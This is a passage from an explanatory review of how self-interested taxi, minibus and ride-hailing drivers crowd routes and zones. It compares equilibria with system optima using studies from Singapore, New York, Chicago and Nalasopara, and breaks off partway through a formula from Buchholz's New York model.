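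Self-interest can reduce the number of riders served by a larger factor than it reduces profit. Suppose there are 300 drivers, each with a minibus. A short route has 1,000 riders who each bring 3 in profit, and 10 minibuses could carry them all. A long route has 3,000 riders who each bring 1, and each minibus there can carry 10 of them. If all 300 drivers work the short route, each earns 10, which is also what the long route offers, so no driver gains by switching. Together they earn 3,000 and serve 1,000 riders. With 10 drivers on the short route and 290 on the long one, they would earn 5,900 and serve 3,900 riders, which is about 1.97 times the profit and 3.9 times the riders.

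Jalota and Tsao proved that the ratio for riders is at most 1 plus the result of dividing the highest profit per rider on any route by the lowest. Here the limit is 1 + 3 = 4. Since profit per rider can vary by any amount between routes, no single limit applies to every city.

Jalota and Tsao's strongest remedy is to tax some routes and subsidise others with the proceeds. The planner picks an allocation, calculates what drivers on each route would earn under it, and sets tolls and subsidies that bring earnings on every route to the average. In the example, each of the 10 drivers on the short route pays about 280 and each of the 290 on the long route receives about 9.7. All 300 then earn 19.7, compared with 10 at the equilibrium, with no outside money. Unlike the charges in Courcoubetis and Dimakis's model, this scheme returns the whole gain to the drivers. They proved that the scheme can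 make any allocation an equilibrium, and that this equilibrium is the only one if, on every route, drivers profit from each rider and riders strictly prefer a minibus without a queue to the alternative. The scheme is hard to enforce because somebody has to know which routes the drivers work, and informal operators are hard to monitor.

Regulators and drivers' associations more often control fares. Setting fares close to operating cost, with tiny differences between routes to steer drivers, can bring the number of riders arbitrarily close to the optimum. Drivers then earn almost nothing. Fares that guarantee drivers a minimum income also work if riders would still prefer the minibus at those fares. However, even with the best possible fares, the worst-case ratio for drivers' profit is still 2.

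### Wild goose chases

The bound of 2 also depends on how crowding affects time. Li and colleagues require that a job not take each driver less time when drivers complete it at a higher rate. This condition fails in the ride-hailing model in *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis, 2025). The model is a mean-field game, in which there are so many drivers that each responds to the overall distribution of the others and none affects it alone. The platform matches each customer with the nearest free car, and customers who wait too long for a match give up.

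Under this rule, the drive to the customer is short when many drivers are idle, because a new customer has a driver close by. It is also short when many customers are waiting, because a driver who has just finished a trip has a customer close by. The drive is longest when few drivers and few customers are waiting. As drivers serve more customers and the queue shrinks, pickups therefore get longer, then shorter again once idle drivers accumulate.

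This example uses the paper's formulas and ordinary parameters. In each square kilometre, two customers appear every minute and wait one minute on average before giving up. Cars travel at 30 km/h, and a trip takes 10 minutes. With 25 drivers per square kilometre and no limit on how far the platform may send them, the system has three equilibria.

| Idle drivers per km² | Drive to the customer | Customers served |
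|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 minutes | 100% |
| 0.17 | 2.4 minutes | 100% |
| 0 | 3.2 minutes | 95% |

The last row is what economists call a "wild goose chase". Drivers spend so long reaching distant customers that none is ever idle, and because none is idle, the next customer is likely to be distant too. Drivers also lose the 5% of customers who give up. With pickups limited to 2, 3 or 4 km, Li and colleagues still found up to three equilibria around this density, and the worst lost roughly 5–10%.

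In theory, the loss approaches 100% as customers become infinitely impatient, in a very large region with just enough drivers for the good equilibrium to exist. Only extraordinarily impatient customers would bring the loss close to that limit. With the parameters above and 23 drivers per square kilometre, the same formulas give a bad equilibrium that serves 92% of customers when they are willing to wait a minute on average, and 78% when they are willing to wait only six seconds.

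Unlike the other losses in this section, this one comes from the dispatch rule. Drivers in a single region go where the platform sends them, so fully cooperative drivers under the same rule could get stuck in the same bad equilibrium. Drivers' own choices matter when there are several regions and they can reposition between them. The number of possible equilibria then multiplies, since each region may be in a good or a bad state.

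Li and colleagues' remedy is to limit how far drivers travel for a pickup and to keep adjusting that limit, because three equilibria can remain under a fixed one. Their rule uses two matching radii, one for a new customer looking for an idle driver and one for a newly free driver looking for a waiting customer. Both change with the rate at which drivers become available, to minimise each driver's waiting time plus pickup time. The best choice makes the two radii equal. Waiting plus pickup time then always increases with the rate at which drivers serve customers, as the condition requires, and only one equilibrium remains. In a city with several regions, that equilibrium may still fall short of the optimum.

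Li and colleagues also simulated a day in a single region of 100 square kilometres with 200 drivers. The adjustable rule served 87.0% of customers. A fixed radius of 3 km served 86.8%, a difference well within chance variation, while a radius of 0.5 km served only 59.1%. The simulation therefore supports the rule mainly as a way to avoid a bad radius. A platform already using a good radius would gain little from the rule on an ordinary day.

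### Typical losses

A worst-case ratio doesn't show how often drivers come near that limit. Jalota and Tsao checked how near it the four-seat auto-rickshaws in Nalasopara, India, come. These carry passengers on 18 fixed routes between a railway station and the surrounding neighbourhoods. Jalota and Tsao took travel times and fares from a local organisation, used census data to estimate demand at about 90,000 riders each evening, and computed the equilibrium and the optimum for different numbers of drivers.

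With up to about 1,300 drivers, the equilibrium mostly gave 9–23% less profit than the profit-maximizing policy and 9–29% fewer riders than the ridership-maximizing policy. In theory, these losses can reach at most 50% for profit and 75% for riders on these routes, as the most profitable riders bring in three times as much as the least profitable. A driver who earns about 250 rupees loses 25 to 75 rupees in profit. Changing the demand estimates by up to 20% either way gave broadly similar results.

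These losses come from a model that assumes drivers are perfectly selfish. Jalota and Tsao had no count of the actual drivers, so they inferred a range of 750 to 1,250 from reported earnings. They also assumed that running costs are 80% of every fare. With these limitations, the losses are well above the 2% in the 40-taxi example and well below the worst case.

The loss from self-interest vanishes above about 1,300 drivers, as it nearly did with 400 taxis in two zones. Each driver's income still keeps falling as more drivers join.

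## What did the Singapore taxi study model, and what did it find?

Agussurja and Lau (2011), in *A POMDP model for guiding taxi cruising in a congested urban city*, simulated one guided taxi in central Singapore among 250 others whose drivers kept to their usual habits and did not react to it. The guided taxi had a passenger 84% of the time, compared with 75% for a taxi that always headed for the nearby zone with the fewest empty taxis and 66% for one that wandered at random. Agussurja and Lau ended by asking what would happen if every driver had such a guide.

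In a 2012 study of Singapore taxis, Agussurja and Lau simulated a fleet in which every taxi received cruising advice. They computed the advice once for fully cooperative drivers and once for rational, self-interested ones. Compared with the drivers' existing habits, the cooperative policy cut cruising time by about 30% and the rational policy by about 20%.

### How drivers cruised in July 2009

Singapore had about 24,000 taxis in 2009, making some 850,000 trips a day. Agussurja and Lau obtained a month of movement records from a large operator and summarised those from Monday to Thursday. The taxis spent roughly half their operating hours cruising, and this share hardly varied over the day. They spent little time driving to booked passengers, so the study concentrates on passengers who hail taxis in the street.

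Empty taxis gathered in the busy zones. In one busy zone, they built up before each surge of passengers, thinned out during it and then built up again. In a quiet zone, the number of empty taxis stayed roughly proportional to the number of trips, except in the early morning. Agussurja and Lau call this cruising "greedy", but attribute it to the drivers' inability to see where the other empty taxis are. Equally self-interested drivers who could see them might behave quite differently.

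To reproduce these habits in a simulation, they fitted a Markov chain, a model in which each taxi moves at random between states at fixed rates. All drivers have the same rates and ignore one another. The model treats a zone as a queue in which taxis wait for passengers. If an average of μ passengers appear and x empty taxis arrive each minute, a taxi waits 1/(μ − x) minutes on average. With 10 passengers a minute, the wait is half a minute when 8 taxis arrive each minute and two minutes when 9.5 do. The percentages above compare the guided fleets with simulated drivers who follow average habits. Real drivers may do better or worse.

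### States, moves and rewards

The two guided models advance in one-minute steps. At each step a taxi is cruising, occupied or off duty, and only a cruising taxi makes a choice.

| State of the taxi | Choice | What can happen in the next minute | Reward for the minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising in zone k | Stay, or try a neighbouring zone | It finds a passenger with chance μ_k/n_k. Otherwise it stays, reaches the neighbouring zone or goes off duty | μ_k/n_k |
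| Carrying a passenger from zone k to zone l | None | It finishes the trip with a chance that depends on the two zones | 1 |
| Off duty in zone k | None | It returns to cruising with a fixed chance | 0 |

In the table, μ_k is the number of passengers per minute in zone k, and n_k is the number of taxis cruising there. The formula gives a probability, so it needs a cap at 1 for when passengers outnumber taxis, but Agussurja and Lau do not print one. A driver who finds a passenger does not choose the destination, and the probabilities of each destination come from the records.

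In the model, the reward for a minute of cruising is the probability of finding a passenger in that minute, and fares are not counted. Going off duty earns no reward, so no driver would choose it. Drivers instead go off duty at random, to represent rests and shift changes.

Agussurja and Lau call the rational version a stochastic congestion game. Every minute, the drivers play a congestion game over the zones, and their moves and chance together determine the next minute's game. The cooperative version is a Markov decision process, in which one decision-maker, here the central operator, chooses step by step while chance affects how the state changes. In both versions, the guides have access to the position of every taxi.

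### One algorithm for both policies

Agussurja and Lau compute both policies with value iteration, which works backwards from the last minute. Take a state s of the whole fleet with t minutes left. A joint action a consists of one move for each taxi. For every joint action, the algorithm works out what each driver i can expect:

V(a, i) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · [Rⁱ(s′) + vⁱ(s′, t − 1)]

The sum runs over the states s′ that the fleet may be in a minute later. P is the probability of each state, and Rⁱ is driver i's reward there. The last term, vⁱ, is the reward driver i can expect after that if everyone follows the policy the algorithm has already found for the remaining t − 1 minutes. It is zero when no minutes remain.

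This gives a payoff table like the one for the two taxis, with a cell for each joint action. The computations for the rational and cooperative models differ only in how they choose a joint action from this table. The rational model uses a function named FINDNASH to pick a Nash equilibrium, while the cooperative model uses FINDOPT to pick the joint action with the highest total payoff. The algorithm stores the resulting payoffs and uses them to build the table for the minute before.

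In the earlier example of the station and the hospital, FINDNASH would send both drivers to the station, for a total of 13 fares, while FINDOPT would split them between the two places, for a total of 19.

Kearns, Mansour and Singh (*Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, 2000) proved that picking an equilibrium in each table produces an equilibrium of the whole game. If no driver can gain by deviating later, the current table correctly shows what a driver would get by deviating now, and no driver gains by doing so from the chosen cell. But a table can have several equilibria, and choosing different ones can lead to policies with different totals. Agussurja and Lau do not specify which equilibrium FINDNASH returns, so the 20% figure describes one equilibrium among possibly many.

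No computer can list every state that 500 taxis might reach, so Agussurja and Lau use a sampling method from the same paper. For each joint action, it draws m random next states and averages over them. The computation needed for each decision no longer depends on the number of possible states, but the number of sampled futures grows as m^T when the algorithm looks T steps ahead. With 100 samples a step, each sequence of joint actions needs 10,000 sampled futures for two minutes and 10^60 for half an hour. They looked two minutes ahead and repeated the computation every minute.

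Because the algorithm uses sampling, its result is a near-equilibrium, in which a driver can gain only a little by deviating. Kearns and colleagues guarantee this only if all players follow the same run of the algorithm, since small differences between samples can lead separate runs to different equilibria. A taxi company can meet that condition by using one central computer, but separate devices that each draw their own samples might not. Agussurja and Lau do not report how many samples they drew or how large the remaining error was.

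### 500 taxis in the city centre

The simulation covered one weekday in 15 connected zones in and around Singapore's central business district. It included only passengers who started and finished within these zones, and the 500 taxis could not cruise outside them. Passengers who appeared in a zone joined a queue, and the one at the front went to a randomly chosen taxi cruising there.

Agussurja and Lau averaged several runs to get the reductions of 30% and 20%. Most of the reduction came at peak times. Under both new policies, fewer empty taxis went to a busy zone and more went to a quiet one than under the existing habits.

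They say 30% is achievable in theory but expect a real service to end up nearer 20%. The cooperative policy works only if drivers follow it even when they would do better elsewhere, whereas no driver gains by being the only one to ignore the equilibrium policy. The argument is sensible, but the simulation did not test it, because every simulated driver followed whichever policy was in force. Field trials are needed to find out whether working drivers would do the same, and one was later held in Singapore.

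The two-minute horizon weakens the argument further. The policy is an equilibrium for drivers who care only about the next two minutes, but real drivers may care about a whole shift. The algorithm counts at most two minutes of occupied time for a trip, whether it lasts 5 minutes or 40, and does not account for where the passenger will get out. Because the horizon is so short, the 30% saving is not a theoretical maximum, and an operator who planned half an hour ahead might save more.

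### What the percentages measure

The existing drivers could not see each other, but the guides in both new policies could see everyone. The 20% reduction therefore shows what self-interested drivers might gain from better information. The loss from self-interest is the difference between the two new policies, about 10 percentage points.

In a zone with more cruising taxis than passengers, taxis make μ_k pickups a minute however many of them are there, so any advantage of the cooperative policy must come from zones that have too few taxis at equilibrium.

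In this model, self-interested drivers move until the ratio of passengers to taxis, μ_k/n_k, is about the same in every zone. If there are enough taxis for all the passengers, each zone then has enough. Self-interest divides the taxis correctly when the zones differ only in scale, as they do here.

The exception is a zone so quiet that a single taxi there would do worse than the average taxi elsewhere. If half of the 500 taxis are cruising and a trip takes 12 minutes, the 250 occupied taxis finish about 21 trips a minute, so a cruising taxi finds a passenger about once every 12 minutes. Drivers would avoid a zone altogether only if it produced fewer than five passengers an hour, which is unlikely in a central business district.

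Much of the 10-point gap probably comes from how taxis' positions change from one minute to the next. Passengers take taxis to places where demand is different, and an empty taxi can only move to a neighbouring zone. The equilibrium policy may also tell drivers to choose at random between zones, so by chance too few may go to one of them. A central operator avoids this by assigning each taxi, so part of the gap may come from coordination rather than from drivers obeying the operator. Sampling errors may also affect the two policies differently. Agussurja and Lau do not separate these causes.

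In another respect, the model may understate how much self-interest hurts the fleet. It lets a lone taxi find every passenger who appears in its zone, up to one a minute. Real drivers miss people on the next street, more often in spread-out zones than in compact ones. If the model included this, busy zones could attract too many drivers, as with the 40 taxis, even if there were enough taxis for everyone.

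Every taxi is always occupied, cruising or off duty, so if taxis cruise less, they must spend more time with passengers or more time off duty. In the model, a taxi can go off duty only while it is cruising, which suggests that less cruising would also mean less time off duty. Taxis would therefore probably make more trips.

If cruising takes half of on-duty time, as in the 2009 records, the cooperative fleet's 30% cut in cruising raises the occupied share from 50% to 65%, and the self-interested fleet's 20% cut raises it to 60%. By this rough calculation, the cooperative fleet would make about 8% more trips. If cruising takes only a quarter of the time, as it did for the taxi that earned 75% in Agussurja and Lau's 2011 simulation, the difference is about 3%. In both cases, the loss in trips from self-interest would be far below the worst case of half.

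More trips need more passengers, and it is unclear where they would come from in the simulation. Agussurja and Lau describe passengers who queue but don't mention any who give up. If everyone waits until they get a taxi, nearly the same number of people travel under every policy. Cruising could then fall by 30% only if taxis spent more time off duty, or if drivers' existing habits left long queues at the end of the day. The records can't settle this because they track taxis and don't include people who gave up waiting.

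Agussurja and Lau do not report trips served, passengers' waiting times or off-duty hours, which would show which explanation is right. They also give no error bars, so it is unclear how much the 10 points would vary from run to run. All the results come from one weekday, one area and one fleet size, although earlier examples suggest that the loss from self-interest depends strongly on the number of taxis.

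### Why the method does not stretch to a whole city

With 15 zones, a taxi has 255 possible states, since it can be cruising in one of 15 zones, off duty in one of 15, or on one of 225 kinds of trip. A fleet of 500 taxis therefore has about 10^1203 possible states. Sampling avoids enumerating these states, but every payoff table still needs a cell for each joint action. If 250 taxis are cruising and each has only two possible moves, a table needs about 10^75 cells.

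Kearns and colleagues note that the computation their method requires grows exponentially with the number of players unless special assumptions are made about the game. Agussurja and Lau do not explain how they searched the joint actions of 500 taxis. They describe their problem as moderate in size and leave the full city to future work.

Finding an equilibrium is also hard. Even for two players and a single payoff table, the problem is complete for the complexity class PPAD. An equilibrium always exists, but no known method finds one in reasonable time for every large table, and most experts doubt that such a method exists. Congestion games played once are easier because they have a potential function.

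This shortcut may not be available when drivers play the game repeatedly, because crowding then also changes where they will be in the next minute and which games they will play. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing*, identify this effect as a major obstacle to finding a potential function for their model. Earlier models of repeated choice could have a potential function because crowding affected only drivers' rewards or costs, not where they went next.

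### Counting drivers instead of naming them

A cruising driver needs to know how many taxis are in a zone, but not which ones. In *Value Variance Minimization for Learning Approximate Equilibrium in Aggregation Systems*, Verma and Varakantham (2020) use the term anonymity for this property, in which rewards and movements depend only on the numbers of drivers. Counting taxis instead of tracking each one reduces the Singapore model from 10^1203 states to roughly 10^208. That is still far too many, so larger models also replace the random counts with a forecast.

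Varakantham, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *Decision Support for Agent Populations in Uncertain and Congested Environments*, did this for the whole of Singapore. They assumed that all drivers are identical and use the same policy, and they divided the day into 48 half-hours. Their method has four steps:

1. Guess a policy and suppose that every driver follows it.
2. Forecast the number of taxis in each zone in each half-hour.
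3. Hold the forecast fixed and find the best policy for one driver.
4. Average this policy with those from earlier rounds and return to step 2, until the policy stops changing.

Step 3 is an ordinary Markov decision process for one driver, so the number of joint actions no longer matters. Fleet size enters only as a number in the forecast, so each round takes no more computation for 8,000 taxis than for 80. When the policy stops changing, it is a best response to itself and therefore an equilibrium.

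The averaging in step 4 prevents drivers from all rushing to a zone that the last forecast showed as empty, finding it full, and all rushing away again. Even with averaging, the method can be slow, because the best policy for one driver sends that driver to a single zone with certainty. Varakantham and colleagues therefore smoothed the choice, so that drivers take better options more often without always taking the best. On an invented city with 40 zones, this cut the computing time from 3,216 seconds to 171. For 8,000 taxis in 83 real zones, the smoothed method found a near-equilibrium within 30 minutes.

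Varakantham and colleagues also counted the people left without a taxi, which Agussurja and Lau did not. Over the simulated day, a driver using the equilibrium policy earned about 40 Singapore dollars more than one using the best of several simple rules, and the fleet served about 5,000 more people. The simple rules represented existing drivers, who spread over the city in a similar way. They did not compute the system optimum, so their results do not show how much a cooperative fleet would add.

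Their proof that the averaging must converge is doubtful because it uses the sum of all drivers' expected earnings as the potential function. That works only if a driver who changes zones leaves everyone else's earnings unchanged, and crowding rules that out, as the 40 taxis showed. The stopping rule is a better reason to trust the results, because a policy that no driver can improve on is an equilibrium regardless of how it was found.

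### Drivers who ignore the advice

The method so far assumes that everyone follows the computed policy. Ahmed, Varakantham and Cheng dropped that assumption in *Uncertain Congestion Games with Assorted Human Agent Populations* (2012). "Uncertain" refers to the taxis' movements, since a driver can choose a zone but a passenger may take the taxi elsewhere. "Assorted" means that drivers differ in how far they think ahead about what the others will do.

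A level-0 driver ignores what the others will do. A level-1 driver expects all the others to be at level 0 and responds accordingly, a level-2 driver expects a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Ahmed and colleagues estimated these levels from the morning movements of nearly 8,000 Singapore taxis and found average levels between 1.2 and 1.6. They then let a share of the drivers follow a best response computed for this mixed population, while the rest kept to the estimated behaviour.

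With 8,000 taxis and 79 zones, the computation converged within two hours, although no theorem guarantees convergence when only some drivers follow the computed policy. Those drivers earned more on average than the others, whether they made up 20% of the fleet or 80%, and their advantage was largest when they were few. The guided taxi among 250 unguided ones was the extreme case, and its lead of nine percentage points should shrink as other drivers acquire the same guide. As more drivers used the policy, fewer passengers went without a taxi.

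A city could therefore introduce such advice gradually, and the first drivers to adopt it would have the most to gain. The result applies only to the rational policy, because Ahmed and colleagues, too, compared it with behavioural rules rather than a system optimum.

### Drivers as a continuous mass

A model can treat the drivers as a fluid, as mean-field games do, and describe the fleet by the share of drivers in each zone. *Learning Individual Policies in Large Multi-agent Systems through Local Variance Minimization* (Verma and Varakantham, 2022) uses this idea to prove that, at equilibrium, all drivers in the same zone can expect the same future earnings. If one driver expected more, another could do better by copying that driver's policy, and this would not add to crowding because a single driver does not change the share in any zone.

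The researchers built a learning method on this result. A central program suggests moves that make the expected earnings of drivers in the same zone more equal, and each simulated driver sometimes follows the suggestion and sometimes plays a best response learned from experience. Both parts are necessary, because drivers can be equally badly off without being at an equilibrium. In a small routing game whose equilibrium is known exactly, a player could save at most 0.023 by switching away from the learned policy, on trips that cost a little over 1. Under the best competing method, a player could save up to 0.110.

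Verma and Varakantham also simulated 1,000 drivers in 111 zones, using records from a taxi company in a large Asian city. With their method, drivers earned 3–5% more on average than with the next best learning method. The method achieved this even though it aims for an equilibrium rather than the highest total earnings, but the rival methods also learned policies for self-interested drivers.

The fluid model is an approximation, and its error can be large when a game has many steps. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, studied how well a mean-field game describes a game with N players. The gain a player can get by deviating from the mean-field solution shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the constant of proportionality may grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the worst case, the solution is inaccurate unless N is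 on the order of 2^H for a game of H steps. By that estimate, 8,000 taxis would be enough for about 13 steps, but a day of 48 half-hour steps would need on the order of 10^14 taxis.

These are worst cases, and the taxi problem may be much easier to solve. Yardim and colleagues also proved that solving a mean-field game can be as hard as finding an equilibrium among many individual players. Researchers know fast methods for games in which crowding lowers rewards but does not affect how players move. Crowding lowers rewards for cruising taxis, but it also affects how they move, because the number of taxis in a zone determines each one's chance of leaving with a passenger. The main reason to trust the large taxi computations is therefore that they converged when researchers ran them.

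*Routing and charging game in ride-hailing service with electric vehicles* (2023) uses a similar model but adds charging to the drivers' choices. It finds that self-interested drivers crowd the charging stations as well as the service zones. *Online constraint satisfaction for Markov decision process congestion games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2019) uses a game of the same family to calculate tolls for ride-hailing drivers in Manhattan.

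The largest of these computations uses individual roads instead of zones. In the model of Gao and colleagues, each driver decides at every junction which road to take and whether to accept an order, and traffic slows as vehicles fill a road. Computing an equilibrium for 300,000 vehicles on a simplified map of Chicago, with 933 junctions and 2,950 road links, took them about 22 hours on one workstation.

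Their formula for finding passengers also allows for vehicles and passengers missing each other. When one passenger appears for every two empty vehicles, each vehicle has a 50% chance of finding a passenger under the Singapore formula and about 33% under theirs. An extra vehicle on a street that already has plenty of empty vehicles therefore still adds a few pickups, rather than none as in the Singapore formula.

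Gao and colleagues also tested what happens when drivers look only as far as the next drop-off. They invented a city where an airport and a downtown area have equal demand. Most airport passengers travel to quiet suburbs, while most downtown passengers stay downtown. Drivers who looked further ahead preferred downtown more than the short-sighted drivers did, because they counted the fares available after the first trip. The Singapore study's two-minute look-ahead is even shorter and would not capture this difference.

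The Chicago model can have many equilibria, and in one small example it has infinitely many. Gao and colleagues started each computation from three random arrangements of the vehicles and kept the equilibrium with the highest profit, so their figures describe the more profitable outcomes of self-interested driving. They assume that all vehicles act independently but note that a company such as Waymo might direct its whole fleet centrally. *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025) applies mean-field methods to central control. The equilibrium studies of 8,000 taxis and 300,000 vehicles did not compute a system optimum for the same city, so they don't include the comparison that Agussurja and Lau made with 500 taxis.

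## Do working taxi drivers behave like the rational drivers of the models?

The equilibria computed for Singapore and Chicago describe drivers who always play a best response. Working drivers may not, and a real fleet can fall short of its system optimum for several reasons at once. Drivers may search in one place even though they know of a better one, or they may lack information and would search elsewhere if they could see the other empty taxis. Self-interest also reduces the number of trips the fleet makes, even when every driver is well informed and makes no mistakes, as it did with the 40 taxis.

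Agussurja and Lau simulated guidance that cut self-interested drivers' cruising time by 20%. Their guidance both corrected drivers' mistakes and supplied information they lacked, so the cut can't be attributed to mistakes alone. Finding out how many mistakes drivers make requires comparing them with an equilibrium in which drivers know only what real drivers know. New York's trip records allow a rough comparison of that kind.

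### Testing for an equilibrium in New York

In *Drivers learn city-scale dynamic equilibrium*, Zhang and Ghanem applied their theory of competing firms to taxis, treating each driver as a small firm and each stretch of street as a market. They used 870 million trips that about 50,000 regular yellow-cab drivers made between 2009 and 2013. A driver's strategy is the share of working time that goes to each street, counting both time spent searching there and time spent on trips that begin there. In the theory's single equilibrium, all drivers divide their time among the streets in the same way, and every street they search brings in the same revenue per unit of taxi time.

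To check whether drivers search alike, researchers sorted the streets into ten groups that each supplied a tenth of all pickups. A driver who searches like everyone else should get about a tenth of their pickups from each group. The researchers called a deviation large if more than 15% of a driver's pickups would have to change group to match the average. On Tuesday to Thursday evenings in the springs of 2011 and 2012, only 3.66% of drivers had a deviation that was both large and statistically significant.

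Most drivers therefore searched alike, at least at the level of ten groups, but this doesn't show that they searched well. Drivers would also search alike if they all copied the same bad habit, or if they obeyed a planner who gave everyone an equal turn on every street.

The test of whether every street brings in the same revenue per unit of taxi time is more informative. Fares closely follow the length of a trip, so it was enough to compare each street's revenue with the time taxis spent searching it. The records don't show where empty taxis drove, so Zhang and Ghanem assumed they took the shortest route from each drop-off to the next pickup. They used only weekdays between 6 and 7 p.m., when the average search lasted three minutes and left little time for detours.

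Most streets had a similar ratio of search time to revenue, but streets with little revenue appeared to get too much search time and those with the most revenue too little. Taken at face value, this means drivers were neglecting the best streets rather than crowding them.

The estimated routes may account for much of this. The method spreads search time evenly along a route, but a driver may spend longer near the place where a passenger appears, so it probably undercounts the time on busy streets. Drivers also spend time on quieter streets because that is where many trips end. The busiest tenth of the streets had 42% of pickups but only 32% of drop-offs, so drivers often have to drive back empty. The theory leaves out this travel and lets drivers divide their time among streets however they like.

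Revenue was also fairly steady over the working day, at about $29 an hour from 8:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. and $33.50 from 6 p.m. to 4 a.m. Drivers who could choose their hours freely would even out that difference, but New York had too few taxis for everyone who wanted to work at night, and a night lease also cost more.

### An extra thousand taxis

Zhang and Ghanem used the change of shift to measure the effect of crowding, because the number of taxis on the road changes much faster between 5 and 6 p.m. than at other times. The average driver's hourly revenue was $2.53 lower for each additional thousand taxis. This estimate is rough because demand also changes as people leave work.

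If 7,000 taxis are out and each earns $33 an hour, one more taxi also earns about $33 but reduces the others' earnings by about a quarter of a cent each, or about $17.70 in total. The fleet gains only about $15, so more than half of the newcomer's revenue is money other drivers would have earned.

This doesn't necessarily mean that taxis are on the wrong streets. As with the 40 taxis, that depends on how the share taken from colleagues varies between streets, and the shift-change figure is a citywide average. Zhang and Ghanem argue from theory, not from the trip records, that the equilibrium does not in general maximise the industry's total income, and they did not estimate how much more the drivers could have earned.

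### Newcomers and green cabs

In theory, drivers can learn the equilibrium from experience or by imitating others. Zhang and Ghanem tested this by comparing new drivers with experienced ones who worked from 2010 to 2013. They ranked all the drivers by how far they strayed from the common pattern of pickups. Among newcomers who stayed at least a year, the median rank fell by 10 to 20 percentile places in the second year. Those who stayed longer then levelled off, straying no more than the experienced drivers. Zhang and Ghanem concluded that new drivers learn the equilibrium within a year.

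Some of this improvement may be an artefact. Drivers who started partway through the spring had fewer pickups that season, and small samples stray further from the average by chance. The newcomers who stayed longest also strayed less from the average than others who started with them, so the drivers who remain look alike partly because the unusual ones have left.

Other studies do suggest that drivers learn. Zhang and Ghanem review a study of New York taxis by Haggag, McManus and Paci, which found that experience of a particular neighbourhood affected how drivers searched after dropping someone off. Another study in their review, of 11,200 drivers in Shenzhen, found that high earners owed much of their advantage to learning about demand. That fits less well with a fleet in which everybody soon plays the same strategy. Drivers can choose the same places to search but go there at different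 times.

The launch of green cabs in New York on 8 August 2013 provided another test. They could pick up passengers in the street only outside the core of Manhattan, roughly north of 96th Street on the east side and 110th Street on the west. In theory, the new competition would lower revenue there, and yellow-cab drivers would move towards the core, where they still had no rivals, until revenue was equal across the two areas again. As predicted, yellow cabs made a smaller share of their pickups in the area bordering the core in the last two months of 2013, excluding the holidays, than they had in 2012.

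The shift is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The theory is about where drivers spend their time, while the records cover only where they found passengers. Even if yellow-cab drivers had kept to their old routes, green cabs would have taken some of their passengers outside the core, and the share of yellow-cab pickups there would have fallen.

### Why Singapore looks different

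New York's drivers seem to have been near an equilibrium, though the busiest streets had, if anything, too few taxis. In Singapore, Agussurja and Lau found that drivers crowded the busiest zones, and the equilibrium they simulated performed much better than the drivers' actual habits.

Part of the conflict comes from how they describe the traces. They point out that drivers spent the most time cruising in zones with the most trips, but drivers at an equilibrium would do that too. The relevant measure is the number of taxis per passenger. In one busy zone, drivers gathered before each surge of passengers, but they may have been sensibly arriving early. The evidence that Singapore's drivers did badly therefore rests mainly on the simulation.

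Information explains more of the difference between the New York and Singapore results. Unlike the guides in the Singapore simulation, a New York driver knew at most what a typical evening was like. The New York tests also pool many evenings, so a street with too many taxis on Tuesday and too few on Wednesday could look balanced. New York's drivers could therefore have passed the tests even if they were as badly informed as Singapore's. On this reading, most of Singapore's 20% comes from missing information and only a little from mistakes. No one has tested this explanation directly, but it requires the fewest differences between the two cities' drivers.

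The size of the areas also matters, because a district can have too many taxis overall while its best corner has too few. Singapore's zones are whole districts, while the New York study used about 6,000 stretches of street, so both findings could be true of the same city. The shortest-route assumption would bias the New York results towards showing too few taxis on busy streets. Singapore's records tracked the taxis themselves, so they do not have this problem.

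Market structure is a less convincing explanation. One company, ComfortDelGro, ran more than 15,000 of Singapore's 24,000 taxis. *Frictions in a Competitive, Regulated Market* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Salz, 2019) reports that owner-drivers held about 40% of New York's licences and that some 70 companies, averaging 115 taxis each, rented out the rest. A dominant company that directed its drivers would spread them out more, so concentration should have made Singapore's busy zones less crowded. Schaller's study of taxi markets in 43 North American cities and counties, which *Drivers learn city-scale dynamic equilibrium* also reviews, found that drivers gather where trips are dense whatever the rules on entry and licences.

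Bookings may have made more difference. Singapore's passengers could call an operator, who broadcast the request to nearby taxis and gave the job to the driver who promised to arrive soonest. New York's yellow cabs could take only street hails, but a Singapore driver in a busy zone was also in range of booked jobs. Agussurja and Lau left these jobs out when they computed better cruising policies, so some of the cruising that counts as waste in their simulation may have earned drivers money.

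### What decentralised search costs

Tests for an equilibrium can't measure the loss from self-interest, because trip records leave out the people who never found a taxi. Economists have estimated this missing demand with structural models, in which they assume that people act rationally and work out what demand and costs would produce the observed behaviour. Once the model fits, they can change one feature of the market and compute a new equilibrium.

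Buchholz (2021), in *Spatial Equilibrium, Search Frictions and Dynamic Efficiency in the Taxi Industry*, estimated a model of where New York's yellow-cab drivers choose to go, and Fréchette and colleagues estimated a model of the hours they work. Brancaccio, Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2020), in *Search Frictions and Efficiency in Decentralized Transport Markets*, built a theory that covers taxis, trucks and ships and estimated it for dry bulk cargo ships.

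| Estimate | What changes | Gain in surplus | Gain in trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz, New York | Drivers search where one more taxi does the most good for everyone | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Buchholz, New York | Taxis and passengers in the same neighbourhood always meet | 23.5% | 24.4% |
| Fréchette and colleagues, New York | A dispatcher sends the nearest empty taxi | 6.9%, passengers only | 12.2% |
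| Brancaccio and colleagues, shipping | Prices reflect each voyage's effect on everyone else | 6% | 13.5% |
| Brancaccio and colleagues, shipping | Ships and cargoes meet without any search | 14% | 36.5% |

Surplus is the benefit to customers beyond what they pay, plus the profit of the drivers or shipowners. For ships, the last column shows the volume of trade.

The first row comes closest to the gap between equilibrium and system optimum. Buchholz calculated it from 27 million trips in August and September 2012, dividing New York into 39 locations and following the weekday day shift in five-minute steps. The drivers in the model look ahead to the end of the shift. They know the average demand at each place and time, but not how demand that day will differ from it.

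From the recorded pickups, Buchholz first computed where the empty taxis must have been if the drivers were at an equilibrium. Pickups m in a location with v empty taxis follow the formula

m = v(1 − e^(−λ/(αv))),

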